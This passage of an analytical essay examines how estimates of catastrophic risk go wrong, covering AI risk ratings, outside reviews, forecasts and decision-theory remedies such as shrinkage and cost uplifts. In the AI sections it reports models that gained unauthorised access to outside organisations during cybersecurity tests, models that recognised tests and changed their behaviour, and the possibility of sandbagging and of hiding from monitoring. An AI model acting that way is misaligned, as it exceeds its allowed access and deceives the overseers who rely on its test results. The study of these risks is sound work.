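No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so analysts can't check estimates of that risk against a record, as they have for railways and reactors. They can still ask which errors are likely to affect the estimates. Developers rate the danger of their own systems in words such as "low", while experts and forecasters state probabilities. Some researchers have proposed models that add up the losses from imagined disasters. No single error affects all of these estimates, and some errors make the danger look too large.

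### Adding disasters that have never happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument close to Quiggin's about omitted possibilities. It sorts catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on history covers only the first kind, and may assume that nothing worse is possible.

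They propose that one group write detailed stories of AI disasters and that another, experienced in insurance, estimate how likely and costly each one is. An agency would then add these figures to the losses from events that have happened. American law already requires insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material over Atlanta.

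In the mathematical version, disasters of type k strike at random λ_k times a year on average and cost ξ_k each, so the expected yearly loss is λ_k × ξ_k. An analyst who doesn't work through the scenarios might still notice a share π_k of the imagined danger. Her estimate is then lower than the fuller one by

Σ (1 − π_k) × λ_k × ξ_k,

where the sum runs over the imagined types of disaster.

Suppose AI systems cause two accidents a year that cost $50 million each, for a known loss of $100 million a year. Suppose they could also cause a power-grid failure that would cost $10 billion and a military accident that would cost $200 billion. If insurers put the yearly chance of the grid failure at 1 in 100 and of the military accident at 1 in 1,000, these imagined accidents add expected losses of $100 million and $200 million a year, bringing the total to $400 million. An analyst who identifies only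 a quarter of the added $300 million would estimate $175 million a year, which is $225 million lower.

The analyst's estimate has to be lower than Carpenter and colleagues' fuller estimate, because every imagined event in the model is a loss and she notices only part of the danger. But they measure her bias against that fuller estimate rather than the true cost. If the insurers made both imagined disasters look ten times as likely as they are, the known and imagined dangers cost $130 million a year. The analyst's $175 million is then too high, and the fuller estimate is three times the true cost. Both estimates leave out any dangers that nobody has imagined.

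The proof also makes the simplifying assumptions that insurers' errors in estimating losses average out to zero and that disasters strike independently, although Carpenter and colleagues admit that one successful attack may lead to others. The scenarios must not overlap, because two scenarios that include the same grid failure would count its cost twice. The model leaves out AI's benefits, so it can't show whether people overrate the technology as a whole.

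Carpenter and colleagues also consider the opposite error, in which anxious writers and insurers might exaggerate a disaster so much that a regulator bans or delays something useful. They hope to prevent this by keeping the writers and insurers separate, so that the insurers can read a terrifying story and still give it a probability near zero. But they concede that people who work through many scenarios may become overconfident about the risks they haven't considered, while someone who has never tried may assume that the unknown danger is huge. If she adds an allowance for it, her estimate could be more pessimistic than theirs.

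### How a developer rates its own models

Anthropic assesses whether its Claude models might act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Researchers call such behaviour *misalignment*. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic used nearly the same words in February 2026, but raised the rating that August in its *Risk Report*.

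| Date | Models assessed | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

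Nobody can test the calibration of these ratings, because "low" has no stated numerical value. The August rating does have a mathematical structure, however. For the dangers it covers, Anthropic breaks the risk down as

risk = Σ P(i) × H(i) × U(i),

where i is a type of misalignment, P the chance that it exists, H the harm to expect if it does, and U the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent. The sum covers misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Anthropic describes these quantities in words such as "unlikely" and does not put numbers on them.

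Anthropic considers eight pathways by which an AI could cause harm, including sabotaging safety research, escaping to outside computers and undermining decisions in major governments. A separate claim, headed "Threat modeling is sufficient", covers all other pathways. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that ruling out eight pathways doesn't rule out the rest. Anthropic planned its defences with those eight in mind, so its success against them is a poor guide to how it would handle one it hadn't foreseen. Rasmussen's team had the same problem with its list of reactor accidents.

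The rating also depends heavily on a single assumption, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and act without leaving signs that Anthropic's monitoring would detect. Much of the other evidence is that nobody has seen severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if someone would have seen it had it been there. A model that could hide from one check could probably hide from the others too, so adding checks helps less than it would if they failed independently. Anthropic acknowledges, as Mowshowitz notes, that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false.

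Tests can also mislead when the system being tested can detect them. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and made the engine run cleaner during it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. A model that behaves better in tests, or does worse than it could on a test of dangerous skills, will look safer than it is. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes a similar warning in the company's October 2026 share-sale filing. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, so the warning doesn't show how often this happens.

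Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, which makes outside reviews valuable. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its separate "very low" rating for the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined the August misalignment rating. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

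METR had much more access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It found weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments and thought the models the company had in July might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up METR's position as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk was low.

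Anthropic kept the "low" rating for misalignment risk when it released Mythos 5.2 soon afterwards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the rating but complained that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition whether a slightly stronger model has crossed a threshold. If each model is compared only with the one before, small increases in risk could add up to a large one without changing the rating.

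### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that this had prompted it to review its own tests, and that it had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations.

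*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious. In all four cases, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

The fourth break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't know about it when it rated that model's risk "very low" in February. But the rating concerned contributions to a catastrophe. It gave no probability for smaller break-ins, and none of the eight pathways describes a model attacking an unrelated organisation because it treats a real system as part of a test. The earlier ratings therefore made no prediction about whether such incidents would happen.

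SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the higher rating in August to the incidents, but Anthropic's reasoning was less direct. Mowshowitz quotes the company as concluding that its claims, taken at face value, still implied a "very low" risk, but choosing "low" because it had become more uncertain. In effect, Anthropic allowed for the chance that its argument was wrong, as Ord and colleagues recommend for very small risks. Nobody can tell whether it allowed enough without numbers.

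The incidents are better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring than about the chance of catastrophe. The company had argued that a misaligned model would probably try to do harm more than once, that some attempts would happen in monitored places, and that staff would catch at least one and stop the rest. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of detection, ten attempts will all go unnoticed only about 3 per cent of the time. But if all ten happen where nobody is monitoring, more attempts don't increase the chance of detection. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed its break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement led it to look.

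Anthropic also disclosed that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment, says that the gap worsened the rating for that danger too. These surprises support Quiggin's view that omissions make estimates too optimistic, although favorable surprises are less likely to be discovered, because a safeguard that works better than expected rarely leads to an investigation.

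Limited break-ins are compatible with a low estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose one account of AI puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100. If the chance of a break-in was 50 per cent on the first account and 90 per cent on the second, seeing one multiplies the odds in favour of the second by only 1.8. Someone who favoured the first account by 9 to 1 would still favour it by 5 to 1. If the first account had instead put the chance of a break-in at 1 per cent, the same person should now favour the second by 10 to 1. Nobody wrote down these probabilities in advance, so people can easily disagree about how surprising a break-in is.

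To analyse the break-ins the way reactor analysts analyse near misses, someone would have to estimate the chance that each would have led to lasting, large-scale harm. If that chance was 1 in a million for each of Anthropic's four incidents, the combined risk was about 4 in a million. If it was 1 in 1,000, the combined risk was about 4 in 1,000.

That estimate depends partly on why the models did it. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic found no evidence of its models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. A model that mistakes a real organisation for part of an exercise seems less likely to cause a catastrophe later than one that does the same thing without that mistake. But the same mistake could still be dangerous in a more capable model.

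### A trial with beginners in the laboratory

Tests can also show that people have overestimated a danger. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory biology. Among the 153 beginners, 5.2 per cent of those with AI assistance achieved the main outcome, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. An earlier exercise at the research organisation RAND, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, also found that a language model made little difference to teams planning an imaginary biological attack. Anyone who assumed that a model with expert knowledge would give beginners expert skills would have been too pessimistic about the models in the trial.

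The two percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the true effect of AI could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 9 percentage points in the success rate to an increase of 6, and an increase of 6 would nearly double the rate. The trial is strong evidence against a very large effect on these tasks but weak evidence against a moderate one.

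The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are more capable. Mowshowitz quotes an exercise with Mythos 5.2 in which 13 of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. This was their own opinion, and the exercise had no comparison group. The evaluators also found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was. The exercise doesn't overturn the trial, but it suggests that the result may not hold for newer models. An estimate of AI risk that is too pessimistic when analysts make it can be too optimistic a year later as the technology changes.

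### What experts and forecasters say

In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose pandemic forecasts Clancy used, also forecast risks from AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.13 and 12 per cent. These gaps don't show which group is biased, and some of the experts' extra concern may come from a general pessimism about many dangers.

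Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and found that the answers depended on the wording. One group gave a median probability of 5 per cent to AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent to the same outcome happening because people could not control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The two groups' answers are inconsistent by at least a factor of two, but that doesn't show which figure, if either, is too high.

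Forecasters do have a track record on AI, and they have often underestimated its progress. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger, since that depends on why their estimates of danger were low. Suppose a forecaster gave very powerful AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and put the risk of extinction at 0.38 per cent because she expected people to control it. If she becomes certain that such AI will arrive by then, her estimate of the risk rises only to 0.42 per cent. Faster progress has a much larger effect on estimates for early dates. If she raises her chance of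 powerful AI by 2030 from 10 to 50 per cent, her estimate of a catastrophe by then should rise fivefold, other things being equal.

Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but it could also produce better tools for doing so. A forecaster who was wrong about the mathematics contest has reason to reconsider both effects, but the contest is not evidence about which is larger.

### Multiplying the steps to disaster

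An analyst can also break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. He gave the following probabilities for events by 2070, each given that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
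| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Critics say that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the estimate too low, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 1. Six steps at 0.6 each give about 5 per cent, while six at 0.8 give 26 per cent, so an analyst who is slightly too doubtful about every step can underestimate the risk by a factor of more than five.

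The answer will also be too low if she forgets to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose she thinks people are equally likely to be careless or careful with AI, and that each of six steps has a 90 per cent chance if they are careless and a 30 per cent chance if they are careful. If she gives each step the average probability, 60 per cent, and multiplies the six together, she gets 5 per cent. The right answer is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.3⁶, which is 27 per cent. If the first few steps have happened, people are probably careless, so she should have given the later steps a higher probability.

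An estimate based on a single chain of events also leaves out other routes to the same disaster, which is the same error as omitting an accident path from a reactor study. Three independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give a total risk of about 14 per cent.

However, a chain can just as easily exaggerate the danger. If the analyst leaves out a necessary step that has a 50 per cent chance of happening, her estimate is twice as high as it should be. A long chain also makes its final outcome look unlikely, even when that outcome is safety. Suppose humanity will survive only if six safeguards all work, and each has an 80 per cent chance of working given that the others do. The chance of survival is then 26 per cent and the chance of catastrophe 74 per cent.

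Breaking the problem into steps still helps people find where they disagree. Two analysts who estimate the risk at 5 and 26 per cent can discover that they differ only about whether safe AI is hard to build, and look for evidence about that. The probability obtained by multiplying the steps together needs at least one check by a different method, such as listing the ways the catastrophe could be avoided.

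### Probabilities without evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that writers on humanity's long-term future often defend a surprising claim by giving it a modest probability, such as 1 per cent, without offering substantial new evidence. One of his main targets is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that humanity faces great danger now but will be extremely safe for a very long time if it survives. He thinks such a claim needs extensive argument before it deserves even a small probability that affects decisions.

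One per cent is a large probability for one detailed story among many, even though it sounds cautious. If 200 stories about the future are mutually exclusive, they can't each have a 1 per cent chance, because the total would be 200 per cent. An analyst who can't refute a story may still have good reason to put its chance at one in a million or less.

Thorstad's opponents reply that a negligible probability also needs support, because being nearly certain that a technology will not transform the world within centuries is a strong claim about the limits of technology. They add that a critic can't dismiss the hypothesis just by showing that it is unlikely. If it has a 1 per cent chance of being true and would make an action worth a million units, it adds 10,000 units to the action's expected value. To ignore it, a critic has to argue that its probability is far smaller, such as one in 10 million,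 at which it would add only 0.1 units.

That arithmetic is correct, but it can't show which probability is right, and the decision may depend entirely on a number with little evidence behind it. If Thorstad is right, the error leads people to overestimate the benefits of preventing extinction, which depend on how long and how well humanity would live if it survived. It doesn't necessarily lead them to overestimate the chance of extinction itself.

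His demand for evidence applies to both high and low estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. A survey answer of 5 per cent is not strong evidence that the risk is 5 per cent. Nor does the absence of a catastrophe so far strongly support an estimate of one in a million, because the systems people fear most do not exist yet.

Doubt about an argument might show that a claimed risk of one in a billion is too low, but an estimate of 10 or 50 per cent for AI catastrophe could move either way. Suppose someone puts the chance at 10 per cent but thinks her argument has an even chance of being worthless. Her estimate should fall to 5.5 per cent if she would otherwise say 1 per cent, and rise to 20 per cent if she would otherwise say 30 per cent. To know which way to adjust it, she needs a reason to expect more or less danger that doesn't depend on the argument she doubts.

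## The view that a biased estimate should be corrected and then used

Defenders of expected-utility reasoning can accept much of the evidence that risk estimates are too optimistic. They think an analyst should correct the numbers and then calculate as usual, just as a navigator whose compass points five degrees too far east can subtract five degrees and keep using it. Ord and colleagues describe their correction for faulty arguments as an appeal to a weak form of decision theory, and say it could mislead people only if decision theory itself were flawed. This slightly overstates the case, because a correct formula still gives a wrong answer if the numbers put into it are wrong.

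On this view, a town that fears ruin should reflect that fear in the utility it assigns to ruin. If it also treated ruin as more likely than the evidence suggests, it would count the same worry twice.

### Selection and scarce data

The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse is *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate part of the way towards the average for options of that kind. Suppose the true values of such options are normally distributed with average m and standard deviation t, and an estimate e has a normally distributed error with standard deviation d. The best figure to use is then

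m + w × (e − m), where w = t² / (t² + d²).

Suppose developments in a region are worth $2 million on average, with a standard deviation of $1 million. Consultants value a warehouse at $3.5 million, with a typical error of $0.5 million, and a novel chemical plant at $5 million, with a typical error of $2 million. The consultants' estimates get weights of 0.8 for the warehouse and 0.2 for the plant, with the rest of the weight on the regional average, so the corrected values are $3.2 million and $2.6 million. A council that compared the raw estimates would have chosen the plant, although the warehouse has the higher corrected value.

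The less people understand an option, the more its corrected value depends on the prior. If the council's figure for the regional average is $3 million too high, the warehouse's corrected value is $0.6 million too high, but the plant's is $2.4 million too high. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. It proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to make a poor prior less harmful.

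An analyst with many similar options can also learn the prior from the estimates, as Smith and Winkler do in a hierarchical analysis. If the standard deviation is $1 million for the consultants' errors and $1.4 million for their estimates across fifty sites, about half the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between sites, so w is about 0.5. The method doesn't help with a plant that is the first of its kind.

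When the record is short, the engineer can correct her estimate by using the predictive probability that led her to raise the flood wall. She can average over families of distributions as well as over parameters, though only over families she has considered. If she gives a 90 per cent probability to a family in which the river tops the wall in 1 per cent of years, and 10 per cent to one in which it does so in 6 per cent, her overall figure is 1.5 per cent.

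### Uplifts from past projects

Neither method allows for a cost that nobody listed. To account for such costs, the British government relies on its record of past projects. *The Green Book* (2026), the manual for appraising public spending published by the finance ministry, HM Treasury, says officials must raise their estimates of cost and duration, and lower their estimates of benefits, at the outset. They should base these adjustments on the average error in their own organisation's past forecasts or those of similar bodies. If they have no such evidence, they can use standard percentages from HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which come from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald.

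| Type of project | Starting uplift to capital cost | Target by contract award | Starting uplift to building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% | 25% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% | 54% |

The Treasury calls the starting uplifts upper bounds, but they are the average past overruns, measured from the outline business case. A project is non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique or especially complex, so less familiar work gets a larger allowance for cost, as Quiggin would recommend. However, the study covered only 50 projects, so each row is based on few cases.

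Officials can reduce the uplift as they deal with particular risks. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) starts with a £100 million non-standard engineering project, which the 66 per cent uplift raises to £166 million. The officials then identify a risk that would add £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. They cut the uplift to £36 million, for a total of £146 million including the £10 million. The cut stops them from allowing for a risk they have removed, but it is too large unless the risk was certain to happen. If the risk had an even chance of happening, it contributed only £15 million to the expected overrun, and the new total is £15 million too low.

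An uplift corrects for forgotten costs, wishful thinking, selection and dishonest promoters, as long as they distort the new estimate as much as they distorted the old ones. The distortion may grow once promoters know about the uplift, since they can lower their first estimate to make room for it. They can also argue that their project belongs in a reference class with a smaller uplift. The Treasury counts a general hospital as a standard building and a specialist hospital as a non-standard one, so reclassifying a specialist hospital as a general one could cut its uplift from 51 to 24 per cent.

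Larger samples make the averages more reliable. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) draws on 2,522 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects. It adds 56 per cent to the cost of a railway at the first business case and still adds 30 per cent at the last. It also cites a study of 420 building projects in Turkey in which forecasts from a reference class were more accurate. A newer edition has since come out, so the percentages may have changed.

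The Treasury's guidance has no standard figures for benefits or most operating costs, because Mott MacDonald lacked the data. Officials can instead work out a *switching value*, which is how far an estimate must change before the project stops being worthwhile. In one of the Treasury's examples, an initial investment of £2 million could rise by 29 per cent, to £2.58 million, before the net benefit disappeared. The project would still be worthwhile after the uplift for a standard building, but not after the uplift for a non-standard one. An official can therefore sometimes make the right choice knowing only roughly how large the bias is.

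### Checking the argument

No comparable list of past errors exists for arguments that put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues recommend several checks instead. Other people can repeat the calculation or look for an independent theory that gives the same answer. If the model also predicts smaller, more frequent accidents, they can compare those predictions with the record. A "blue" team can try to assess the risk objectively while a "red" team tries to show that the danger is real, and the two teams can criticise each other's work over several rounds.

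These checks catch different mistakes. Repeating the calculation might have saved the Mars probe that NASA lost because of a mix-up in units, but it would not have fixed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, because anyone repeating his calculation would also have left out radioactivity.

The value of a red team depends on which flaws it would catch. Suppose it would catch 80 per cent of serious flaws and never report one that wasn't there. If it finds nothing, a 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong falls to about 0.2 per cent. Hiring ten more teams with the same training might hardly lower that chance further, because they would probably miss the same flaws.

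### Leaving room for "something else"

An analyst who suspects that her list is incomplete can add a final row for everything not on it. Quiggin doubts that this residual event gives much useful insight. For example, the council valued the chemical warehouse's licence at $1.9 million a year. Suppose it now assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to "something else". If that event would cost $10 million, the licence is still worth $1.89 million. If it would cost $3 billion, the licence is worth −$1.1 million. The council can't tell which figure to use because it doesn't know what the event is.

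Refusing the licence also needs a "something else" row, since the chemicals might end up in a worse building across the river. If the council gives both options the same residual probability and loss, the two rows cancel out and the comparison is unchanged. The extra row affects the decision only if the council expects worse surprises from one option than from the other, which is what is in dispute.

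Analysts can sometimes estimate the size of the bias from past records. American reactor models had left out about 30 per cent of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010. If those were as dangerous on average as the ones the models included, an analyst should divide the modelled frequency by 0.7, turning 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year into about 1 in 70,000. Correction is also easier in medicine. Carpenter and colleagues point out that doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so with a new drug the main question is how often it occurs.

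Carpenter and colleagues' proposal for AI leaves fewer risks in the residual row but can't estimate those that remain, because insurers can price a disaster only after someone has imagined it.

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Researchers on software reliability have a method called *conservative Bayesian inference* for people who know too little to state a full prior. Someone assessing the software that shuts down a reactor might be unable to give a probability to every possible failure rate, but willing to say she is 90 per cent sure that the software fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Many priors fit that statement, and she uses the one that gives the most pessimistic estimate.

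Before any testing, the worst prior puts 90 per cent on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 10 per cent on software that always fails. The expected failure rate is just over 1 in 10. Now suppose the software passes n tests without a failure. Let a be 1 in 10,000, and let p be the failure rate if her confidence is misplaced. The expected failure rate becomes

[0.9 × a × (1 − a)ⁿ + 0.1 × p × (1 − p)ⁿ] / [0.9 × (1 − a)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ],

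and she chooses the p that makes it largest. Software that always fails could not have passed, so p has to be high enough to matter and low enough to have a fair chance of surviving the tests. After 1,000 tests, the worst p is about 1 in 900, and the expected failure rate is at most 1.4 in 10,000.

The method gives useful answers when people can run a thousand tests, but nobody can do that for a possible planetary catastrophe. Without such tests, an assessor who was 90 per cent sure that the risk was tiny could not get her figure below 1 in 10, and somebody would still have to defend the judgement that 90 per cent was right.

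The result is also an upper bound on the expected risk, and is usually higher than the risk a decision-maker actually expects. If she believes in expected utility, she can use this bound to approve an option that is acceptable even under the worst prior. But if she rejects every option that fails this test, she has adopted the multiple-priors rule that Al-Najjar opposes.

### A risk of one in a million

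Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million a year. A council thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the report's argument is wrong, in which case the risk could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. It will pay for extra protection if the risk is above 1 in 100,000. The corrected risk is 0.99 × 1 in a million, plus 0.01 × the risk if the argument is wrong.

| Risk if the argument is wrong | Corrected risk per year | Pay for protection? |
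|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million | Yes, narrowly |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million, about 1 in 10,000 | Yes |

The answer changes when the risk in the first column passes about 1 in 1,100. The council's decision therefore depends on a number that isn't in the report and that somebody has to guess.

Expected-utility reasoning allows the council to give each row a probability and take the average instead of settling on one row. If the three are equally likely, the corrected risk is 38 in a million and the council should pay. If their probabilities are 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the corrected risk is about 8 in a million and the council shouldn't pay. The average depends mainly on the probability given to the worst row, which is probably the hardest to judge.

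The calculation shows where more work would help. If a refined model cut the report's figure to one in a billion, every corrected risk would fall by only about 1 in a million, and the council would make the same decision with either set of weights. But if the red team described above examined the argument and found no flaw, the corrected risk with equal weights would fall from 38 to about 8 in a million, and the council could save its money.

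### What to state beside the number

A bare "one in a million" gives the council none of this. The report should state that the figure assumes the argument is sound, and should estimate how likely the argument is to be wrong and how large the risk might be if it is. It should give the grounds for each estimate, such as how many similar analyses later needed serious correction. It should also give the switching value, so that the council could debate whether the risk if the argument is flawed is above or below 1 in 1,100. That question is more manageable than whether the report is trustworthy.

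A report should also specify what kind of number its main estimate is. HM Treasury defines a central estimate as the most likely value, but allows officials to use the expected value instead. The two can differ widely, as they did for the warehouse. The Treasury also asks for a range, but warns that ranges often miss rare, extreme outcomes, so a report should list those separately, each with its probability and cost.

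For ordinary projects, decision-makers can use the range of past overruns to estimate how likely a project is to turn out worse than expected. The Department for Transport gives the example of a road with benefits of £200 million and an expected cost of £117 million after the uplift, a central ratio of benefits to costs of 1.7. Based on the record of similar roads, there is about a 26 per cent chance that the cost will rise enough to push the ratio below 1.5, which is more useful for a minister to know than the central ratio.

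### Correcting the same error twice

An analyst who applies every remedy at once will overcorrect. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* explains that optimism bias is measured against the estimate without the contingency planners had already added, so a bias of 20 per cent doesn't mean their full forecast was 20 per cent too low. Suppose a railway has a basic estimate of £100 million, a contingency of £12 million and a final cost of £120 million. The full forecast of £112 million was £8 million too low. Adding 20 per cent to it gives £134 million, which is £14 million too high. In the research the note describes, costs rose by an average of only 7 per cent beyond the uplifts and contingencies then in use.

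To avoid this, she can remove contingencies and compounded cautious assumptions, so that the estimate reflects expected values, before she corrects it. She also has to check whether her corrections overlap. An uplift based on final costs already includes the effect of selecting attractive projects, so if she also shrinks the estimates for selection, she will correct for that effect twice.

But even an estimate based on cautious inputs may need an upward correction. Suppose the one-in-a-million report used such pessimistic inputs that its figure is 80 times the expected risk, assuming its argument is sound. Removing that caution would lower the corrected risk by about 1 in a million. The possible 100 in a million from a faulty argument would remain, because pessimistic inputs don't account for the chance that the whole argument is wrong.

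### Invented corrections

Critics can object that a precise correction based on guesses is worse than no correction. The Treasury itself warns that assigning probabilities to scenarios can introduce "spurious accuracy" when officials try to value flexibility. A council that reads "11 in a million" may not realise that the second digit means nothing and that even the first could be wrong.

Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to have accurate values for the chance that an argument is wrong or the risk if it is, but they think crude values are enough to change how people see the original figure. Someone who uses the report's number uncorrected is also guessing, because they have in effect set the chance of a flaw at zero, which is harder to defend than 1 per cent. The council can reduce the false precision by stating the answer as "somewhere between 2 and 100 in a million".

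The objection has more force when the decision depends on the guess. A developer could put the risk given a flaw at 1 in 2,000 and a campaigner at 1 in 500. Neither could refute the other, but only the campaigner's figure would mean that the council needs extra protection. The council could ask people with no stake in the project to choose the figure before they know where the threshold lies. That would make it harder to rig the answer, but the figure would still be a guess if they had no evidence about what happens when such arguments fail.

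## The view that poorly understood risks call for precaution

After a council has corrected its estimate, a developer's guess and a campaigner's guess may still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Quiggin thinks that when a risk is poorly understood, the council should also decide who has to prove their case. He would keep the calculation but ask advocates of a risky innovation for more than a calculation in its favour.

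### A burden of proof beside the calculation

In a liberal society, people and companies may generally do what they like unless someone shows that it endangers others, so critics of a new chemical have to prove that it is harmful. Strong versions of the precautionary principle instead require the chemical's maker to prove that it is safe. The best known is the Wingspread statement, which environmentalists, scientists, lawyers and policymakers agreed on in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautions even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The weaker Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

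The burden of proof matters because scientists are slow to claim that an effect exists. Suppose 1 per cent of people get a disease, and a chemical doubles that rate. Researchers who study 100 exposed people will find two cases on average. Three cases would not meet the usual standard of proof, because there is an 8 per cent chance of finding at least that many if the chemical is harmless. They would need at least four, which they would find only about one time in seven. A regulator who treats "no proven effect" as "safe" would therefore usually approve the chemical. Quiggin points out that reluctance to claim an effect is cautious only when the safe choice is to act as if there were none.

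However, he doesn't ask innovators to prove beyond reasonable doubt that their product is harmless. In his view, only a very pessimistic rule such as *maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, could justify that standard. Maximin makes sense in a game against an opponent who gains whatever you lose, but nature is not such an opponent. A council that followed maximin would refuse the chemical warehouse even if the chance of an explosion were one in a trillion, because the worst outcome would be the same.

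Quiggin compares precaution to an engineer's safety margin. In critical applications, engineers start with the design that best balances cost against the calculated risk of failure, then add a margin based on experience and rules of thumb. A bridge cable that has to hold 10 tonnes might be made to hold 30. The extra strength protects against some unforeseen dangers, such as an unusually heavy lorry or unexpected rust, but not if the anchor pulls out of the rock. Engineers who add a margin still build the bridge, so the analogy supports moderate caution better than refusal. Someone who prefers to correct estimates could add that a margin learned from past failures is much the same as the Treasury's uplifts.

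Quiggin declines to define the precautionary principle precisely, because a precise definition would need a formal model that would also leave things out. This is consistent with his hypothesis, but two officials can then both follow the principle and disagree about how much proof is enough.

### Two rules for someone who expects surprises

Grant and Quiggin later stated two versions of the principle more precisely. Both apply only if the decision-maker has a *secure option*, meaning that nothing she has failed to consider could make its outcome worse. A strategy is open to unfavourable surprises if experience suggests that it could leave her worse off than the secure option because of something she hasn't considered.

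The strong rule excludes every such strategy. The modified rule allows such a strategy if she can add a *fallback option*, a way to back out after a bad surprise with a loss known in advance. That loss must be smaller than the gain she expects if there is no surprise.

Neither rule forbids ordinary risks. Suppose a decision-maker fully understands a project that brings a benefit of 10 and has a one-in-ten chance of causing damage of 20. Both rules allow her to approve it for its expected value of 8, but maximin would reject it because she could end up with −10.

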